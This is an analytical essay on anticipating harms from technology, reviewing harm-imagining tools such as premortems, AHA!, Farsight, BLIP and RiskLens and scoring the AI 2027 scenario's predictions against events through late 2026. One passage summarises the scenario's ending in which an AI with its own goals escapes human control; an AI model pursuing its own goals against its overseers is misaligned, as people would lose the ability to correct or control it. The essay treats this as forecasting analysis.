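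In the filings that Allmendinger and colleagues examined more recently, companies warned of system failures far more often than of harms to society. We can't tell from the filings what the companies foresaw, but a firm that looks hardest for problems that could cost it money will probably miss more of the harms to others. Outside pressure also tends to come late. Andrews notes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that courts are often reactive and that legislators often want evidence of harm before they act.

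### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A good warning can turn out wrong because people act on it. Merton's example was Karl Marx, who predicted that wealth would become ever more concentrated and workers ever poorer. Socialists spread the message and workers organised, which slowed both trends.

Forecasts of harm are hard to score because a warning can prompt people to prevent the harm. Suppose a harm has a 60 percent chance of happening if nobody acts. A public warning has a 75 percent chance of prompting action, and action prevents the harm four times out of five. The harm then happens with a probability of 0.6 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.8) = 24 percent. Someone who issued many such warnings, each giving the odds as 60 percent, would look far too pessimistic, although every warning was correct and useful. Publishing 24 percent instead might not help, because fewer people might act on the lower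 figure, and the true chance would then rise.

Forecasters can get around this by predicting what will happen *if nobody acts*. But others can then score the prediction only if nobody acts. Because people are more likely to ignore weak warnings than convincing ones, the scored warnings would be worse than average.

The argument is also convenient for anyone whose prediction failed. To use it fairly, they should be able to point to something people did after the warning that could plausibly have prevented the harm. The fears about GPT-2 don't meet that standard, because OpenAI released the full model anyway. The argument is stronger for the year 2000 problem. Engineers had warned that many computers would misread the date, and companies and governments spent years repairing them, though people still argue about how much would have gone wrong without the repairs.

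### When "unintended" is an excuse

Most of these explanations assume that developers did not see the harm coming. Parvin and Pollock argue that developers often could have foreseen it, and that the phrase "unintended consequences" helps them avoid saying so.

Parvin and Pollock describe a conversation between a scholar and an enthusiast for "smart cities." The enthusiast praises a central traffic system that would clear the road for ambulances. The scholar raises mass surveillance, the danger of hacking, and the long wait that patients would still face at the hospital. "There are always unintended consequences," the enthusiast replies, and the discussion ends. None of the problems she raised was hard to foresee, but calling them unintended lets him admit that they exist and leave them to somebody else. Parvin and Pollock add that developers are quick to take credit when a side effect turns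 out well.

Frank de Zwart, a policy analyst, argued in 2015 that scholars too readily assume officials did not know about the harm their policies would do. Often the officials knew and went ahead anyway. Scholars should then ask why they went ahead, which is a harder question than what they overlooked.

The coffee-shop conversation is a composite of several that Parvin and Pollock had over the years, so it illustrates the excuse but doesn't show how common it is. Do and colleagues describe a real case, in which a researcher worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. The researcher had not anticipated this, though it should not have been much of a surprise, since the funder wanted it. The researcher accepted it because "that is kind of why they were funding us".

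The objection is weaker when people could foresee that an effect might happen but not whether it would. Anyone could have guessed that an AI tutor would help some students and let others avoid thinking, but a university could not have predicted from this that its students' grades would fall by 0.37 standard deviations. It would be unfair to blame the university for not knowing the figure, but the possibility of harm was a good enough reason to try the tutor on a few classes before offering it to everyone.

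It can be right to go ahead despite a foreseen harm. A city might decide that faster ambulances are worth some loss of privacy. Parvin and Pollock's objection still applies if officials knew about that loss, accepted it, and later called it unintended.

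## Which methods help people imagine harms before release?

People can miss even obvious harms if they never ask what could go wrong. Several methods help them ask before they release a product. The simplest needs only a pen and some colleagues, while newer ones use language models or records of past harm.

### The premortem

In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the exercise in a 2007 article for Harvard Business Review. A school that plans to introduce an AI homework assistant might ask its staff to imagine that it is next June and the school has withdrawn the assistant. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons. They take turns reading these aloud, and the team changes the plan to address the most serious problems. Writing alone first keeps the head teacher's opinion from influencing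 what others say. Because everyone has to explain the failure, people can raise doubts without seeming disloyal.

Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. He cited a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, and many articles have repeated the figure since.

The experiment doesn't support that claim. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington varied whether an event lay in the past or the future, and whether it was certain or only possible. Placing it in the past made little difference. People who treated the event as certain gave longer explanations, and more of their reasons described specific events. But the researchers measured the length and type of the explanations, not whether they were correct. At most, the 30 percent figure can describe how many more reasons people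 gave. The result also suggests that the useful part of the instruction is "it has failed", and that asking people to look back from next June adds little.

### Crossing people with failures

A premortem depends on what the participants happen to think of. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) tries to make the search for harms more systematic with a grid. Each row is a stakeholder, meaning a person or group the system could affect, and each column is a way the system could go wrong. A language model, GPT-3, suggests the stakeholders. The 16 columns are the combinations of four two-way distinctions, such as whether the system raises a false alarm or misses a real case, and whether it errs once or repeatedly.

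The software turns each cell into an unfinished story. In one, you are a job applicant whom the system has wrongly rated as unqualified, and you have to say how this might harm you. Buçinca and colleagues gave the stories to GPT-3 and to 98 crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. The stories covered AI used in hiring, loans, content moderation, monitoring of workplace messages, and medical diagnosis.

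Of the 4,113 answers collected, only 7 percent were judged to be nonsense or not a harm. People often described different harms for false alarms and missed cases. When a system missed abusive messages, more answers described language that demeans a group, and when it wrongly accused someone, more described lost jobs and opportunities. Telling people that an error was severe or repeated made no clear difference.

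For hiring, the crowd came up with an average of 11.1 kinds of harm per stakeholder, and GPT-3 came up with 10.9. Together they came up with 13.6, so about 8.4 kinds appeared on both lists. The combined list drew on twice as many answers as either list alone, and Buçinca and colleagues did not test how much a second batch from the crowd alone would have added.

The researchers then interviewed nine professionals who work on responsible AI. Each professional first listed harms on their own and then browsed the AHA! list. All nine found harms on it that made sense and that they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten the human moderators who review disturbing posts.

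*ECHO* (2025) describes a similar grid with types of bias as its columns. Participants choose up to two harms for each story from a list of options, and ChatGPT-4 answers the same questions. Using a list makes the answers easy to count, but people are less likely to discover a harm that isn't on it.

### A grid for a homework assistant

Suppose the school's assistant is meant to explain homework but refuse to write anything that counts towards a grade. It can err by refusing a fair question or by writing the graded work. The third column covers harms that occur when the assistant works as designed, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge their own columns leave out.

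| Stakeholder | Refuses a fair question | Writes graded work | Works as designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil | Gives up on a topic before a test | Hands in an essay they cannot explain | Stops trying hard problems alone |
| Teacher | Spends lesson time on the missed question | Thinks the class understands the topic | Hears fewer questions and misses common mistakes |
| Parent | Blames the child for unfinished work | Learns of the problem only from exam results | Helps with homework less and knows less about it |
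| Classmate without a computer at home | No clear harm | Gets a lower grade for honest work | Falls behind |

The teacher's entry in the middle column may be the most useful. If homework no longer reflects what pupils understand, the school might not notice until the exams. It could find out much sooner by giving a short quiz in class every month and comparing the marks with homework marks.

The grid doesn't show how likely or how large each harm is. What it covers also depends on who chose the rows. It has no row for private tutors, so it leaves out the customers they could lose.

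### Warnings while a developer works

Few researchers will fill in a grid unprompted. Do and colleagues found that the main barriers were the lack of a formal process and pressure to publish quickly. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) therefore puts warnings inside the software that people already use to build AI products.

Farsight works while a developer writes a prompt, the instructions for a language model. A symbol signals possible risks, and a sidebar shows news reports of related incidents, along with uses and harms that a language model suggests. In the full version, developers can also edit and extend a diagram that branches from uses to stakeholders to harms. Farsight Lite has only the symbol and the sidebar.

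Wang and colleagues tested both versions on 42 Google employees. Participants first listed, without help, possible harms from an email summariser. They then examined a toxic-text detector using Farsight, Farsight Lite or a written guide based on existing methods, with 14 people in each group. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. In this last task, the Farsight group listed an average of 2.4 more harms than in the first and the Farsight Lite group 3.0 more, while the guide group's average hardly changed.

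Most participants began by thinking about technical faults. After using Farsight, more of them started with who would use the system and for what, and more considered how one harm could lead to another.

Twenty-eight of the participants also used a second tool to imagine harms from a maths tutor. They listed about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide. But this count includes harms that the language model wrote and the participant merely accepted, so the unaided task is better evidence that people learned something.

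The extra harms were not rated noticeably more likely or more severe. Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, scored the harms without knowing which tool had produced them. Their agreement was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One harm, that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, received likelihood scores of 1, 3 and 4 out of 4. Wang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the harms stayed the same, but with ratings this noisy, they could easily have missed a difference.

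Participants most often said the hardest part was imagining how different people would use a product. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes another tool, ExploreGen, that focuses on this step. ExploreGen uses a language model to generate possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the EU AI Act's risk categories.

### Searching past harms

People can also start from harms that technologies have already caused. *BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to search 42,405 articles from four technology magazines for harms from social media, voice assistants and virtual reality. The model found 2,616 relevant articles, summarised the harm in each and sorted the summaries by area of life, such as health or politics. The researchers checked 50 summaries and found that 42 were accurate.

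Nine computer scientists then listed harms from the technology they worked on. On average, they named 6.1 from memory, 3.9 more by searching online, and another 7.0 with BLIP. Two already worked on ethical questions, yet several of the nine kept returning to their own research topics until BLIP showed them others.

Everyone used BLIP last, which could bias the result in either direction. Participants had already listed the obvious harms, but they had also had time to warm up. Because they spent longer on BLIP, its advantage is smaller per minute than in total: they added about 0.7 harms per minute with BLIP and 0.5 by searching.

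In a second study, six doctoral students looked for harms relevant to their own projects and saved an average of 7.7 articles each in about 13 minutes. One student, whose model adapted to users' preferences, had not thought that this feature could do harm until they read an article about the dangers of too much personalisation. Only three students said they would use BLIP for future projects. Some felt that questions about harms were not part of their job or that they were not qualified to answer them.

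Tang and colleagues designed RiskLens to find the past incidents that matter most for a new product. It compares the product with each incident on eight features, including the type of technology, the industry and the intended users, and on the wording of their descriptions. For an email marketing service, it recommended a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler program that compared only the wording picked a case in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge.

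GPT-4o judged which program's recommendation was more relevant and chose RiskLens's in 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86 percent. GPT-4o had also extracted the features and scored the examples used to train RiskLens, so it was partly judging its own work. One of the researchers also judged 50 pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86 percent of them, which gives the result some support, although this was not an independent check.

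Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people with experience of AI to write a plan for assessing a product's risks, then revise it after using RiskLens. Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including clarity and completeness. But the study had no comparison group, and people usually think a plan has improved after they spend another hour on it, so the higher ratings may not be due to RiskLens.

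Their suggestions led Tang and colleagues to add 13 features, such as existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. GPT-4o then rated RiskLens better in 91 percent of comparisons, up from 86 percent. But the researchers had also changed the judging criteria to reflect the suggestions, so the increase does not show how much the new features helped.

### Stories from users

In *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) asked members of the public to imagine the effects of AI by writing fiction. They analysed short stories by 106 people in the United States about the future of personal chatbots. Each story needed a setting, characters and a plot that led to a good or bad effect, and the writers then explained why that effect mattered to them.

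About 44 percent of the stories described benefits to individuals, such as encouragement or better work, and 38 percent described harms to them. Harms to society as a whole appeared in 25 percent of the stories, and benefits to society in only 5 percent. In some of the six stories about education, pupils learned well with a chatbot, and in others they cheated or lost their creativity.

Experts had already listed most of the harms, including job losses, misinformation, loss of privacy and overreliance. A few were more unusual. One writer imagined a falling birth rate as people withdrew into conversations with chatbots, and another imagined people giving up religion. Several asked what it would mean to be human if nobody could tell a person's words from a machine's. The categories that Rao and colleagues used for researchers' risks have no obvious place for religion or birth rates. An expert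 may still have raised them, but a planner who relied on those categories would probably miss them.

The AHA! interviews provide more direct evidence that a list of harms from outside sources can surprise experts. One academic had not connected loan applications with mental health. However, the list mixed answers from the crowd and GPT-3, so that idea may have come from GPT-3 rather than a layperson.

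The choice of writers could affect the results. Among white participants, 59 percent described harms, compared with 44 percent of other participants. This was the only statistically significant link in two analyses that each tested nine personal characteristics. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 18 tests would produce about one such link by chance, so the difference may not be real.

### Do the imagined harms happen?

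None of the tests of AHA!, Farsight, BLIP or RiskLens checked whether the imagined harms later occurred. Kieslich and colleagues leave it to future research to find out how common and severe the harms in their stories are.

Tang and colleagues came closest to testing a method over time. They trained RiskLens on products and incidents up to October 2024, then tried it on 150 products from the following 20 months. GPT-4o preferred its recommendations in 85 percent of cases, so the method still worked on newer products. But the test again measured whether an old incident seemed relevant, not whether anything similar happened to the new product.

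*Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* describes language models that researchers trained on news about harms from AI and then used to describe other possible harms. The researchers scored these descriptions for coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility, but a description can score well on all four even if the harm never happens.

The number of harms someone lists is an especially weak test of foresight. Suppose a homework assistant could conceivably cause 100 harms and four of them will happen. Someone who picks ten at random will include 0.4 of the real ones on average, and someone who picks 20 at random will include 0.8. The longer list includes twice as many real harms without any insight, but about 19 of its 20 entries are false alarms. A good test would therefore count both the real harms a list missed and the listed harms that never happened.

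Researchers could test these methods on products that companies released several years ago. They would give participants only what was known before the launch, ask them to list possible harms, and compare the lists with later incidents, complaints and surveys. Any language model used would need to have finished training before the launch, or it might repeat later news reports from its training data. The records would still miss harms that somebody prevented or nobody reported, but those gaps would affect every method tested on the same products.

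### Far-fetched harms, old incidents and similar ideas

When participants used Farsight on the maths tutor, it sometimes suggested that scammers could use the tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims. Some participants found this unrealistic and useless. Others said that even far-fetched ideas helped them think beyond the obvious uses, and one pointed out that people can delete anything silly.

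Deleting entries takes time, though. AHA! produced an average of 823 answers for each use of AI, so a team that spent one minute reading each answer would need almost 14 hours. Participants in the Farsight study also worried that long lists of problems without solutions would cause anxiety or distract people from more useful work. Wang and colleagues responded by adding links to safety resources.

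Buçinca and colleagues defend collecting ideas freely before judging them, because people who look for solutions too early may stop looking for harms. They also warn against using software to rank harms by importance, since any ranking reflects somebody's values. Both points are reasonable, but someone still has to shorten the list. Judging by the Farsight ratings, a quick vote on likelihood would be a poor way to do it. The school could start with harms that are easy to check, such as a gap between homework and quiz marks, and keep a separate list of very serious harms, even those that seem unlikely.

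Tools that rely on past incidents have a different weakness, which is that they cannot show a harm nobody has reported. BLIP also draws on magazines written mainly for technology enthusiasts, so its sources may leave out everyone else. Tang and colleagues add new incidents every month and argue that a case from another industry can reveal a relevant cause. For example, RiskLens suggested a privacy breach at a chatbot company as a relevant case for a digital wallet. But products can change quickly. Autonomous agents made up 1 percent of the products in the first RiskLens collection and 18 percent of those added later, and there are few past failures to learn from when a new kind of agent first appears.

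Language models can suggest harms that have no precedent, but their ideas may be too similar. If 50 companies consult the same model, they could all overlook the same harm. AHA! measured variety within its own lists, which doesn't rule this out. Pang and colleagues had their model summarise articles instead of inventing harms, partly because earlier attempts to have models invent them had produced rather generic results. Adding people helps only if they write their own answers. After a detector flagged the stories of 16 participants, Kieslich and colleagues asked them whether AI had written the stories, and 14 withdrew from the study.

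Buçinca and colleagues recommend using AHA! mainly as a second check, after a team has thought about the harms for itself. Nobody has tested whether this order works best, but it takes little extra effort and gives people a chance to think of harms that the model would not suggest. For the homework assistant, teachers could write their own lists before consulting a language model. They could then show the results to some pupils, who probably know best how they would get the assistant to write their essays.

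## How well do dated AI scenarios match what happens?

The best-known dated storyline about AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which appeared on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 until AI surpasses people at almost everything in late 2027. Many of its events have dates and figures, so people can already check part of it against what has happened. They will have to wait much longer to check the UK government's scenarios for 2030.

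The story depends on OpenBrain building AI systems that are good at AI research, then using them to build better ones sooner. By the end of 2026, AI makes the company's software research 1.9 times as fast, so a year's progress takes a little over six months. The next systems speed it up further. During 2027, OpenBrain goes from automating all its programming to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts. In one of the two endings, the company races on with an AI that has goals of its own, and people lose control. In the other, it slows down and gets its AI to do what people want, but fewer than a hundred company owners and government officials end up with most of the power.

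Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and four colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded that version and repeated the process. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending, and they added the more hopeful one afterwards. This is almost the opposite of the UK method, in which planners first choose a combination of outcomes and then describe how the world got there.

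The team built quantitative models to estimate the dates. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview with a team member, covers the main questions: how fast the length of tasks AI can complete grows, how fast computing power and algorithms improve, and how long it takes to go from superhuman programmers to superintelligence.

### A best guess that the team expected to be early

*AI 2027* is somewhere between a scenario and a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it their best guess and say they aimed for predictive accuracy, but most of them expected events to move more slowly. While they were writing, Kokotajlo's median date for the rapid takeoff in AI moved from 2027 to 2028. Scott Alexander, the blogger on the team, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year and "it would be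 annoying to change".

The most likely year and the median year can differ. Someone might give 2027 a 25 percent chance and spread the rest over the following twenty years. 2027 would then be the most likely single year, but the event would still be three times as likely to come later. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means that events should run slower than the story in about four cases out of five. If the world is somewhat behind *AI 2027*, that is therefore roughly what the team should have expected.

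### What Kokotajlo wrote in 2021

Kokotajlo had already published a year-by-year scenario in August 2021, in a blog post called *What 2026 Looks Like*. He had meant to continue until AI matched human abilities, but lost his nerve and stopped at 2026.

*AI 2027* concedes that the post got many things wrong, but credits it with several good predictions made more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo expected models to reason in writing before answering, companies to use more computing power on each answer, training runs to cost $100 million, and the United States to restrict exports of AI chips. Few people were writing about any of these in 2021. But this list includes only successes, picked out afterwards, so it doesn't show how many other predictions failed.

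Kokotajlo's predictions about society were less accurate. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to become powerful enough to divide the internet into separate ideological camps. According to the newsletter Second Thoughts, a member of the *AI 2027* team has since acknowledged that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". This is consistent with what researchers found in the 2024 elections.

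### Why a detailed story is unlikely to come true

Every detail added to a story makes it less likely that the whole story will happen. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps, and many of them are much less likely than 80 percent.

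People often feel that added detail makes a story more likely, because a detailed story is easier to picture. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1982 with professional forecasters at a conference. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same suspension would follow. The second group gave the higher probability, about 0.5 percent against 0.1 percent, even though a suspension that followed an invasion would also count as a suspension in the first group's question.

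This is a strong objection to treating *AI 2027* as a forecast of what will happen, but a weaker one to using it as a baseline to compare events against, which is how the team defends it. The team writes a concrete trajectory, waits, and checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the team estimates how fast the world is moving compared with the story and shifts its forecasts to match.

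The arithmetic partly supports this defence. If the ten steps were independent, there would be a 68 percent chance that at least eight of them happened, so a story that is almost certainly wrong as a whole could still be mostly right. But the steps in *AI 2027* depend on each other. If AI stopped speeding up research, nearly everything after early 2027 would also fail to happen. The method also requires a judgement about what counts as "roughly on track", and the team published no rule for that in advance. Measuring the pace of events can show that they are late, but not that they are heading towards a different ending.

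### The pace multiplier

The AI Futures Project first graded the story in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, it estimated a pace multiplier, where 1 means the world moved as fast as the story and 0.5 means it moved half as fast.

OpenAI's market value is easy to compare with the story. It was 300 billion dollars when the story came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading company reaches 500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so its value grew about a third as fast as the leading company's in the story.

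Overall, progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, but the figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. If every prediction counts equally, computing power makes up nearly half of the result, and the pace is 75 percent by the mean or 84 percent by the median. The team instead averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave between 58 and 66 percent.

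Averaging by category instead of by prediction can change the result considerably. Suppose the seven computing predictions were exactly on pace, and the other eight, in four categories of two, ran at half pace. The average over all 15 predictions would be 73 percent, but the average over the five categories would be 60 percent. The team preferred to average by category because it cares more about what AI can do than about how much computing power went into it. That reason is sensible, and averaging by category also gave the less favorable result.

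### Hits and misses

| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85 percent | 74.5 percent |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Lead over its closest rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
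| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| China merges its main AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

SWE-bench Verified is a test in which AI systems fix real problems in open-source software. In the scenario, the best score rises 13 percentage points from its starting level of 72 percent. The actual rise was 2.5 points, about a fifth as much.

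By contrast, the revenue forecast in *AI 2027* was far too low, although many people dismissed the scenario as hype when it appeared. The September figures, including Anthropic's revenue of 65 billion dollars a year, come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

METR's measure of task length at an 80 percent success rate had grown at 1.04 times the pace of the trajectory the team's model produced for the story. It had grown at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the team originally published, which contained an error. People who remembered the graph could therefore disagree with people who had read the model about whether the prediction had come true.

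Many of the predictions had no numbers, and the AI Futures Project judged most of these to be on pace. For example, the story correctly predicted that the first AI agents for everyday errands would appear in mid-2025 but struggle to attract users, and that coding agents would start to change how programmers work. The team admits that other passages described things that were already true in April 2025. The team also expected no more chatbot scandals as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users deliberately provoked them, and was unsure how to count the July 2025 episode in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Users had prompted some of that behaviour, but not all of it.

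The story was wrong about China in 2026 in a more important way. In a chapter called "China Wakes Up", the Communist Party reacts to China's lag in AI by pulling the country's AI companies into one national project and making computing power a priority. When the team graded the story again in August 2026, it found no sign of this reaction, though it thought the story was about right that Chinese models trail American ones by some four to six months.

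The team said its biggest error was in forecasting public attention to AI. It had tracked how much Americans cared about AI with one survey question, and the answers had hardly changed. The team wondered whether the question was a bad measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. It may have been, but people who work on AI risk mostly meet others who follow AI closely, so a survey is probably better evidence than their impressions.

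### What the pace implies for the dates

By August 2026 the team's estimate of the overall pace had risen to between 70 and 90 percent of the story's. In the story, AI takes over AI research in 2027, a year that begins 21 months after publication. At 75 percent of the story's pace, those 21 months would take 28 months (21 ÷ 0.75), so the point the story reaches in January 2027 would come in August 2027. At 90 percent it would come in March 2027, and at 70 percent in October.

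The errors grow as the scenario looks further ahead. The story's 2027 ends 33 months after publication. If events keep moving at 65 percent of the story's pace, as in February, the takeoff that fills 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The delay would grow from less than a year at the start of the takeoff to a year and a half at the end.

All of this assumes that the pace stays the same. By August 2026, 16 months had passed, and at 75 percent of the story's pace the world had reached the story's April 2026. The nine months of the story left before January 2027 would take a year at that pace, ending in August 2027, or nine months at the story's own speed, ending in May 2027. The calculation is least reliable for the period that matters most, because in the story AI progress speeds up further progress. If AI contributed slightly less to research than the story assumes, the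 next improvement could come later and delay the ones after it, while a slightly larger contribution could bring them forward.

In February the team updated its model to account for the slower growth it expected in computing power and research staff. This moved the projected takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### The team marks its own work

The team chose what to predict, how to measure it, how to average the results and what counted as on track. It also has a reputation to protect, and its warning about superintelligence is more persuasive if people think its scenario is coming true. In its favour, it published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, and the 65 percent it announced in February did little to support its case.

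The rise to 70–90 percent is hard to interpret because the team changed the list of predictions between the two assessments. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench score, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It is reasonable to stop scoring predictions whose dates have passed, but removing SWE-bench, one of the worst results, raises the average. Removing the computing predictions, which were mostly on pace, probably lowers it. Because the lists differ, nobody can say how much of the rise came from faster progress.

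Another odd figure was the team's multiplier for AI's effect on the speed of research, which was just 17 percent in February. One of the graders explained in a reply at Second Thoughts that this was mainly because the team had decided its original estimate of the starting point was too high, but still measured progress from it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the team thought in 2025 that AI already made research 30 percent faster and would soon make it 60 percent faster. It later decides that the true figures were 10 percent then and 35 percent now. The speed-up has grown by 25 points, most of the expected 30. But compared with the old starting point of 30 percent, it has grown by only 5 points, and 5 ÷ 30 is 17 percent.

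Outside reviewers reached similar conclusions early on. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a review from autumn 2025, found that nearly everything due by August had happened by the end of September and estimated the delay at about one month. The scenario had covered only four months by then, so that delay means events moved at about 80 percent of the predicted pace. The reviewer also noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

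### Critics of the models

The model used to set the dates has drawn harsher criticism than the story. In the model, each doubling of task length could take less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less, an endless series of doublings takes 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months in total. Task length then becomes infinite on a date that depends only on the first doubling time and the rate of shortening, not on how long the tasks are today. The pseudonymous physicist titotal objected in 2025 that this assumption largely determined the forecast and that the team had little evidence for it.

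The objection is sound, and by August 2026 the team had listed disagreement about this assumption among the "huge weaknesses" of relying on task length. The team now gives more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

Naam makes a different criticism, that at an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths in *AI 2027* are 111 times those OpenAI measured in its internal work and 114 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the story's between June and October 2026. The team had graded this same quantity as nearly on pace. Both results can be correct, since METR's tasks are tidier than the companies' real projects. But events in the story depend on AI doing real research, so the companies' measure is arguably more relevant, and by that measure the story is far ahead of actual progress.

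### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Task length is only indirect evidence of the story's main mechanism, and better evidence arrived in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) directly assessed whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the question. The team reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

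METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was therefore making progress 1.7 times as fast. (Four fifths of a doubling, 2⁰·⁸, is about 1.7.) They concluded that the world was five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure, which had looked worst in February.

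Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why the result is also bigger than it sounds. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows as before and overall progress doubles, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast as before, perhaps up to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments is fixed, the speed of discovery rises only with the square root of the work done. Researchers would then have to do four to nine times as much work (2² to 3²). New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra guesses that the figure is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

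Self-reports are poor evidence, though. In a randomised trial run by METR, experienced open-source developers took longer to finish their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment, also stresses that the estimate of ten is very uncertain.

Outsiders can't examine much of the evidence for the doubling. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, and METR acknowledges that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence relies mainly on an index that combines scores on many tests. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If the figure were near the bottom of that range, the world would probably not be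 ahead of the story.

Still, this is the most important evidence so far that the mechanism in *AI 2027* is real. METR had much better access than other outsiders, and several researchers had expected a smaller effect. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR also considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" a further threshold, for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it.

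The finding supported the scenario but counted against the team's model. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had put the chance of a speed-up this large below 4 percent. The team's forecasts have also moved back and forth. In early 2026, Kokotajlo expected AI to automate programming in 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved that forecast to mid-2028. By November, the whole team thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

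Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that a little under 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. That caution seems right. A doubling of the pace at one company over one year is evidence for the first part of the feedback loop, but much weaker evidence that the loop will keep strengthening until AI outgrows its makers, which in the story happens within months. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic's redactions include METR's detailed analysis of bottlenecks.

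### Other scored records

*Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, also described AI matching human researchers by 2027 and an intelligence explosion soon after. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* goes through the essays' claims one by one. It leaves the most important ones open because their dates have not arrived: AI that does the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and a formal US government project to build it by 2027 or 2028.

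The scorecard did not count Aschenbrenner's revenue estimate as a success. He had suggested about 100 billion dollars a year, and in spring 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning less than half of that. But by July, according to Todd, they had reached 100 billion. When a quantity grows this fast, the verdict on an estimate can change in a few months, so it matters a great deal whether the writer gave a date.

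The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with predictions for the following year, which the next edition grades. So far, 33 predictions have been hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, which is 48 percent correct, or 57 percent if a partial hit counts as half. Readers can't judge whether this record is good without knowing how confident Benaich was, because 48 percent would be excellent for a list of even bets but terrible for a list of near certainties.

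Forecasters solve this problem by attaching a probability to each prediction. They can then calculate a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives ten events an 80 percent chance each and sees eight of them happen scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, compared with 0.25 for saying 50 percent every time. *AI 2027* gives no probabilities for its steps, so nobody can calculate its Brier score.

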